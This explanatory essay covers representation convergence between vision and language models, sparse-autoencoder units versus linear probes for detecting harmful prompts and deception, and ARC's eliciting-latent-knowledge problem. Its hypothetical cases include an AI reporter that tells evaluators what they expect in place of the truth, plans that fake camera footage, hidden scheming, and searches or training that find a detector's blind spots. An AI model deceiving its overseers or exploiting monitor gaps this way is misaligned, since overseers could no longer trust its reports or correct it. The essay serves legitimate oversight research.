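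Huh and colleagues compared a vision model with a language model by giving the vision model pictures from Wikipedia and the language model the pictures' captions. For each picture, they found the other pictures whose representations in the vision model were closest to its own. They did the same for its caption in the language model, then calculated the share of neighbours that the two lists had in common. The alignment score is the average of these shares, and would be 1 if the two lists matched for every picture.

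Language models that were better at predicting text had higher scores. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks were also more similar to one another. But the highest score between vision and language was only 0.16, which means that an average of 1.6 neighbours matched in lists of ten. Chance would give about 0.01 for 1,024 pictures, so the agreement is real. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

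"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different networks to converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and networks are biased towards simple solutions. The argument from simplicity is weaker than it looks, because what counts as simple depends on a network's design and, after pretraining, on the features it already has. Networks with similar designs and training data may therefore share a bias that other learners lack.

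Huh and colleagues also prove that convergence happens in an idealised world made up of separate events. For two events a and b, the pointwise mutual information is

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that the events occur close together. If they do so four times as often as chance would predict, the value is 2 bits. One common training method teaches a network to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. With enough data, the similarity between two representations in such a network equals the pointwise mutual information, apart from a constant. If every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events produce the same one, the pictures and the sentences have the same statistics as the events. Networks trained on either will then have the same similarities.

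Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and no picture captures a sentence such as "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that more detailed captions gave higher alignment scores. The proof also assumes that both networks learn from the same pattern of events. Like the theorem about natural latents, it allows for differences in vocabulary but not for different expectations about what happens after t. Huh and colleagues also expect less convergence among systems built for one narrow purpose, which may do better with shortcuts.

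Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occurred together in photographs, and separately by how language models represented colour words. Both arrangements roughly matched CIELAB, a colour space based on human vision. But people produced both the photographs and the text the models learned from, so this doesn't show that a learner without human data would arrange colours in the same way.

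### Tests of the hypothesis

Some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two causes in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Measures that compare the overall arrangement of all the items give higher scores to networks that use more numbers for each item, even when the representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers, so their best match is higher by chance.

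To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. They took as their threshold τ a score that shuffled data exceed only about 5 per cent of the time. An observed score s above the threshold then becomes

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

and anything below it becomes zero. If the observed score is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, for example, the corrected score is only about 0.17.

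Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. For two common measures of overall arrangement, the correlation between alignment and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 and from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. The networks increasingly agreed about which items were neighbours, but not about how far apart those neighbours were. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, named after Plato's student, in which networks converge only on which items are near each other.

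Even this agreement depends on the number of items. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased the collection from 1,024 items to millions. When the lists of neighbours stayed short, agreement between vision and language models fell, while agreement between models of the same kind was stable. With only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbours of a beagle might be the few other dogs, which both models could easily find. With millions, there are thousands of beagles to rank, and a vision model might rank them by pose while a language model ranks them by the story in the caption.

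When each list instead contained the nearest 1 per cent of the collection, or 10,000 neighbours for a million items, agreement between vision and language remained stable. The networks therefore seem to share broad groupings more than fine distinctions, which is what odd exceptions to a category usually are.

Researchers also disagree about what the networks are converging on, according to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), which notes that performance is linked to alignment only on the measure based on shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues found the link with two related measures as well, but both also concern neighbours. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks have similar representations but rejects the platonic explanation as unclear. It argues that the probabilities of events in the world are not themselves a representation,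 so representations can't converge on them.

### What a similarity score can show about a boundary

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects these scores with the disjunction problem in the philosophy of mind. Suppose a creature has an internal state that occurs when it sees a horse, and sometimes when it sees a cow on a dark night. The creature is sometimes mistaken if the state represents horses, but always right if it represents "horse, or cow on a dark night". The second category is gerrymandered, but it fits the creature's behaviour perfectly. Measures of how representations vary together can't show which category the state represents.

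Even a perfect alignment score wouldn't show that two networks use the same categories. Two networks could have identical activations for every word, so that each word has the same neighbours in both and the score is 1. The next layer of one network might still respond to the S direction, and the next layer of the other to the S direction minus the "short" direction, in which case the networks would use different categories.

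However, two networks can have a low alignment score even if they agree completely about categories. Suppose both divide 1,024 items into the same 16 categories of 64, and each item's ten nearest neighbours always belong to its own category, but the networks arrange the items within each category in unrelated ways. Each of an item's ten neighbours in one network then has a 10 in 63 chance of being among its ten neighbours in the other, so the alignment score is about 0.16. This is also the highest score that Huh and colleagues found between vision and language. Many other patterns of partial agreement would give the same score, so their networks need not be like this.

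A single exception also barely changes the score. Suppose two networks agree about all 1,024 items except one word, which one network places somewhere else entirely. That word's own list of neighbours no longer matches. The word also drops out of about ten other words' lists and joins about ten more, so each of those lists differs in one place out of ten. Together, these changes lower the average from 1 to about 0.997.

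To find such a disagreement, researchers have to test cases near the boundary. They can check individual words against known labels, as they did with first letters, or search for adversarial examples.

The design of an image classifier affects how closely its boundaries match people's. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes how Fort and a co-author trained classifiers on several versions of each image at different resolutions and required consistent answers across them. Fooling these classifiers took changes that people could see and understand. For example, an elephant image altered so that the classifier would label it a dinosaur had green skin and spikes. Ordinary classifiers also recognise elephants in normal photographs, so a test on such photographs would show little of the difference between the two designs.

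## What follows for reading or steering an AI by human concepts?

Some proposals for making AI safe depend on the AI sharing people's concepts. They rest on three premises:

1. Capable models form concepts close to human ones, such as "deception" or "harm".
2. Researchers can locate these concepts inside a model.
3. The concepts they locate still match the human ones in the situations where people will rely on them.

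If all three are true, people could detect deception by checking whether the model's concept of deception is active. They could also give an AI goals in terms of the real things it represents, not just what its cameras show.

Each premise can fail because of a different kind of gerrymandering. The first fails if the network itself has odd categories, like those that image classifiers build from patterns people can't see. The evidence that different networks converge supports this premise more for broad groupings than for rare exceptions. The second can fail even when the network has the complete concept, because a sparse autoencoder may find only a version that leaves out some cases. The third fails if researchers have located a grue-like concept, which matches the human one in every case they checked but differs in others.

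### Units and probes for harmful requests

A company that wants to block harmful requests might look for a unit that seems to mean "harmful request". If that unit has gaps like those of the S unit, which was not active on *short*, it will miss some harmful requests. The company could instead train a linear probe on labelled examples.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two methods on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They expected the units to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful units should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

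They trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from one collection and harmless ones from another. They added jailbreaks, texts meant to make a model comply, to some of the harmful requests. They made other harmful requests harmless by changing the task, for example by asking only for the request's word count. The test on unfamiliar data used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks.

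They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single unit could not fit the training prompts. Classifiers that combined about 20 units handled familiar prompts well but did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

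The units did help the researchers find a flaw in the data. One of the units that best separated the two collections seemed to respond to question marks, which set the collections apart because only the harmless one contained questions. The researchers removed several such differences, which probably helped the linear probe too.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) ran a broader comparison on 113 classification tasks. It tested whether adding classifiers based on units to five standard methods improved results, when the method that did best on validation data was used for each task. With plenty of training data, the unit-based classifiers were chosen for 14 tasks, and adding them slightly lowered average performance. They gave no average benefit when examples were scarce or one class was rare. In direct comparisons with a linear probe, they did no better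 when some labels were wrong and did worse when the test data differed from the training data.

Overall, the units beat the standard methods on 2.2 per cent of the datasets. On a subset of 60 datasets, the share rose to 19.6 per cent when the unit-based classifiers could use every token of a prompt instead of only the last, but fell to 8.7 per cent when the standard methods could too.

### How far do missed cases explain the gap?

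Kantamneni and colleagues found one clear example of missed cases in a unit that seemed to mean "mentions of living rooms". The unit had an AUC of 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences. When they translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, and it was not active on the French phrase at all. The English examples did not reveal this exception.

They also tested whether the units had picked up accidental patterns. Removing the units that looked irrelevant raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the three tasks they examined, much less than it had fallen on unfamiliar data. This suggests that the relevant units failed to generalise. But they did not test whether another unit had absorbed the French cases, and the autoencoder may have learned a unit for the English phrase.

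Absorption can't explain the whole gap. It moves a concept's direction from one unit to another but leaves it in the rebuilt activations, so a linear probe trained on those activations should still find it. Smith and colleagues trained such probes and found that their AUC on unfamiliar prompts was 0.048 lower than for probes trained on the original activations. With autoencoders further trained on chat data, it was 0.039 lower. The autoencoders had apparently lost some of the relevant information.

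The results for newer autoencoders support the same conclusion. Matryoshka autoencoders have much less absorption than older designs, but when Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs, the newer ones had only a slight, statistically insignificant advantage. This is a weak test of absorption, though, because their classifiers combined 16 units, and some units could detect cases that others missed.

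Smith and colleagues also suggest that the model may not have a simple concept of harmful intent. A linear probe can add up small contributions from many features, while a classifier limited to a few units can't. If the model has no simple concept, the units may have no holes, and the mistake is to expect a single concept in the model because people have one.

Later work attributes more of the problem to the directions that autoencoders learn. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested autoencoders on new combinations of known artificial features. Replacing the encoder with a method that finds the best set of active units for each input did not close the gap when they kept the autoencoder's decoder directions. With the true directions, the method recovered the features nearly perfectly. Absorption would produce wrong directions, since the merged unit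 for *short* points partly towards S, but other faults could too. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features in artificial data, although they explained about 71 per cent of the variance.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared deception classifiers based on units with ones based on the original activations of Gemma-2-27B. The unit-based classifiers scored the same or slightly lower on most datasets, but some did better in one setting where deception overlapped with other safety-related signals.

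So missed cases explain some of the failures, but probably not most of the gap. Linear probes may not generalise either. Barin-Pacela and colleagues show that when a network packs many features into few dimensions, a probe that fits its training data perfectly can fail on new combinations of features. A probe also needs labelled examples, which people can't provide for questions they can't answer.

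### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) address that problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show under a possible plan. The AI searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these plans keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it and leave a fake, or put a picture of it in front of the camera.

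To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose training a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?". People would train it on situations simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in situations they can't follow.

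At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation of the vault into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds where the diamond is and checks whether that is on the pedestal. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe, and gives that as the answer.

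The two reporters give the same answers as long as people can follow the AI's plans, just as green and grue fit the same emeralds before t. If the diamond is gone but the plan has faked the camera image without leaving a visible clue, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe. The AI can find such a plan by searching for plans that look good.

### When the simulator has the shorter description

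A complexity penalty seems to favour the translator, which only needs to specify where each human concept is in the predictor, while the simulator has to contain a model of how people reason about the whole scene. But the translator's length depends on how far the predictor's ontology, the set of categories in which it represents the world, is from ours, while the simulator's length depends only on its model of human reasoning.

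Suppose people use 1,000 concepts to answer questions about the vault, and a description of how they reason takes 2 million bits.

| Reporter | Predictor's categories close to ours | Predictor's categories far from ours |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 1,000 × 100 bits = 100,000 bits | 1,000 × 5,000 bits = 5 million bits |
| Human simulator | 2 million bits | 2 million bits |

The penalty selects the simulator whenever translating a concept takes more than 2,000 bits on average. If the human answers contain no mistakes, collecting more of them doesn't help.

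Human mistakes in the training answers put the translator at a further disadvantage. Suppose people get 1 per cent of the answers wrong in ways that a model of their reasoning can predict. Encoding these mistakes adds about 0.08 bits per answer to the translator's total description and nothing to the simulator's. Even if the predictor's categories are close to ours, the simulator's total description is shorter after about 23.5 million answers.

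Christiano and colleagues consider training a separate reporter for each type of question. This would help in the example, because translating a single concept takes only 5,000 bits, while the simulator may still need most of the human model. But they see no obvious upper limit on the length of a translation. If the predictor works with fields or atoms, even a rule for counting the people in a room could be very long. They admit that this example is not realistic and that the physical world has a limited number of levels, but they think other kinds of mismatch could have the same effect.

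A large language model may have a different problem. It has learned from human writing, so it probably already has features for predicting what people would say. A reporter that simulates human reasoning could use those features instead of containing its own model of that reasoning, so it could be short even if the language model's other concepts are close to ours.

### Other ways to favour the translator

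Christiano and colleagues tried several other penalties and found a possible failure for each.

| What the penalty discourages | Why it might favour the translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Long calculations | The translator can reuse the predictor's work, while the simulator has to reason from the video | Human reasoning may be cheap to imitate, while translation from a huge predictor is slow |
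| Using the predictor's late calculations | The predictor works out where the diamond is before it works out the video | If a thief disables the camera first, it is clear what people will believe before it is clear whether the theft succeeds |
| Working with many different predictors | The translator depends on the details of one predictor, while the simulator needs only the video | A simulator can check for one particular predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
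| Inconsistent answers across situations | The simulator may report tampering in one case and miss it in a nearly identical one | A reporter may learn to produce answers that pass people's consistency checks |

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest for further ideas. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers varied more with the predictor's state. ARC's *ELK prize results* give a counterexample, in which the simulator uses that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that fit the video. Its answers vary with the state but don't reveal what the predictor represents.

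These counterexamples show that a method can fail, but not that it usually will. Christiano and colleagues look for a method that works however training shapes the model, but they accept that simple training on easy questions might work in practice.

### Where the problem stands

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that feedback on answers can't guarantee an honest AI, even if the feedback is perfect throughout training. If the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside the training data, a training method that doesn't distinguish between equally capable models may produce one that gives the answers the evaluator would approve. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every model that performs optimally will give such answers.

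The proof assumes that the AI and its developers use the same variables, so the problem would remain even if the natural abstraction hypothesis were completely true. But the theorem doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is. It also doesn't rule out methods that distinguish between models with the same behaviour, by looking inside them or by penalising some kinds of calculation.

Some evidence from practice is encouraging. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes an experiment by Mallen and Belrose in which linear probes recovered correct answers from language models' activations even when the models' outputs were wrong.

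*Split Personality Training* trains a second persona inside the model to report on the model's internal states. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead trains a model on evaluations of varying quality and tells it which quality to expect, so that developers can later ask for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. Since no real evaluator is ideal, this relies on the model generalizing from imperfect evaluations in the way developers intend.

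By late 2024, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was no longer pursuing most of the approaches in its 2021 report. It preferred to look for a mathematical explanation of why a model normally reports that the diamond is safe, and then to flag any case where the same report has a different cause. One such case would be a camera filming a picture of the diamond instead of the diamond itself, even if nobody could see anything wrong.

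The plan has since broadened. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes a plan to detect structure as training adds it to a model, and to use that structure to estimate the model's behaviour. *ARC's research agenda* quotes the rule behind this work, which is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, and Goodman's riddle is a good reason for it.

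Explanations can have gaps too. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* points out that an explanation would have to cover a model's hidden scheming even though scheming doesn't affect its ordinary performance. The deadly mushroom clause had a similar problem, because it was important but saved very few bits. In a later comment there, someone who has returned to ARC says that its answers are much clearer in 2026 than they were in 2025. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who now leads ARC again, gives it about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

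### How exact must the match be?

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks thinks approximate concepts are enough for much of what people want. In a discussion of the DeepMind results, he argues that if interpretability will ever be useful, a vague, approximate version should be useful already. He also doubts that the comparison with probes tests how well autoencoders separate concepts, because even a perfect set of units might not generalise better than an ordinary probe.

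Marks's best example is a classifier that predicts people's jobs from short biographies and relies partly on gender. Once researchers know about the problem, they can switch off the units that seem to concern gender, without any labelled data that separates gender from occupation. This can reduce the bias even if the units don't cover every mention of gender. He acknowledges that deleting gendered words also works well, so the task was easier than he had thought.

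A member of the DeepMind team replied that units slightly worse than probes would have been acceptable, but a gap this large implies the autoencoders failed to find the right concepts. Smith and colleagues still agree with Marks that a decent approximation might be enough for some important goals, such as noticing that a model is only pretending to be aligned.

Christiano and colleagues worry about an AI that searches for plans that score well. Suppose a detector wrongly approves one in 10,000 bad plans, which fake the camera image instead of protecting the diamond. If the AI considers 100 bad plans, the chance that the detector approves at least one is about 1 per cent. With 10,000 it is 63 per cent, and with 100,000 it is almost certain. The search then selects an approved bad plan if faking the image scores higher than protecting the diamond. Training a model to avoid setting off a detector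 can have the same effect, because it rewards whatever the detector misses.

The near-perfect probe in the DeepMind experiment does not resolve this worry, because the jailbreaks in that test were meant to get past the model's own refusals, and nobody searched for prompts that would fool the probe. The probe could still fail on such prompts, just as image classifiers that do well on ordinary photographs can fail on adversarial examples.

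This argument depends on whether a human concept has exceptions in cases that people would find obvious if they could see what was happening, and whether the AI's search can reach those exceptions. It doesn't require a precise boundary for every concept. Christiano and colleagues want answers to plain questions, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and it hardly matters for this purpose whether a badly chipped stone still counts as a diamond.

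The two sides also agree more than they seem to. Marks thinks interpretability could help to distinguish a model that gives its own best answer from one that gives the answer people expect, which is the problem of the two reporters. Another participant doubts that this problem will arise in practice if developers put enough effort into collecting suitable data. Christiano puts the chance that existing methods break down before broadly superhuman AI at 20 to 30 per cent. He thinks they could probably last that long in principle, although developers might still apply them badly.

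The required accuracy therefore depends on how people use the concept. A researcher who uses a unit to form a hypothesis can test that hypothesis in other ways, so a missed case does little harm. A monitor for ordinary requests can tolerate rare misses if no single miss is disastrous. But if an AI chooses its plans by their score on a concept, or developers train it against a detector, even a very rare exception can determine what the AI does.
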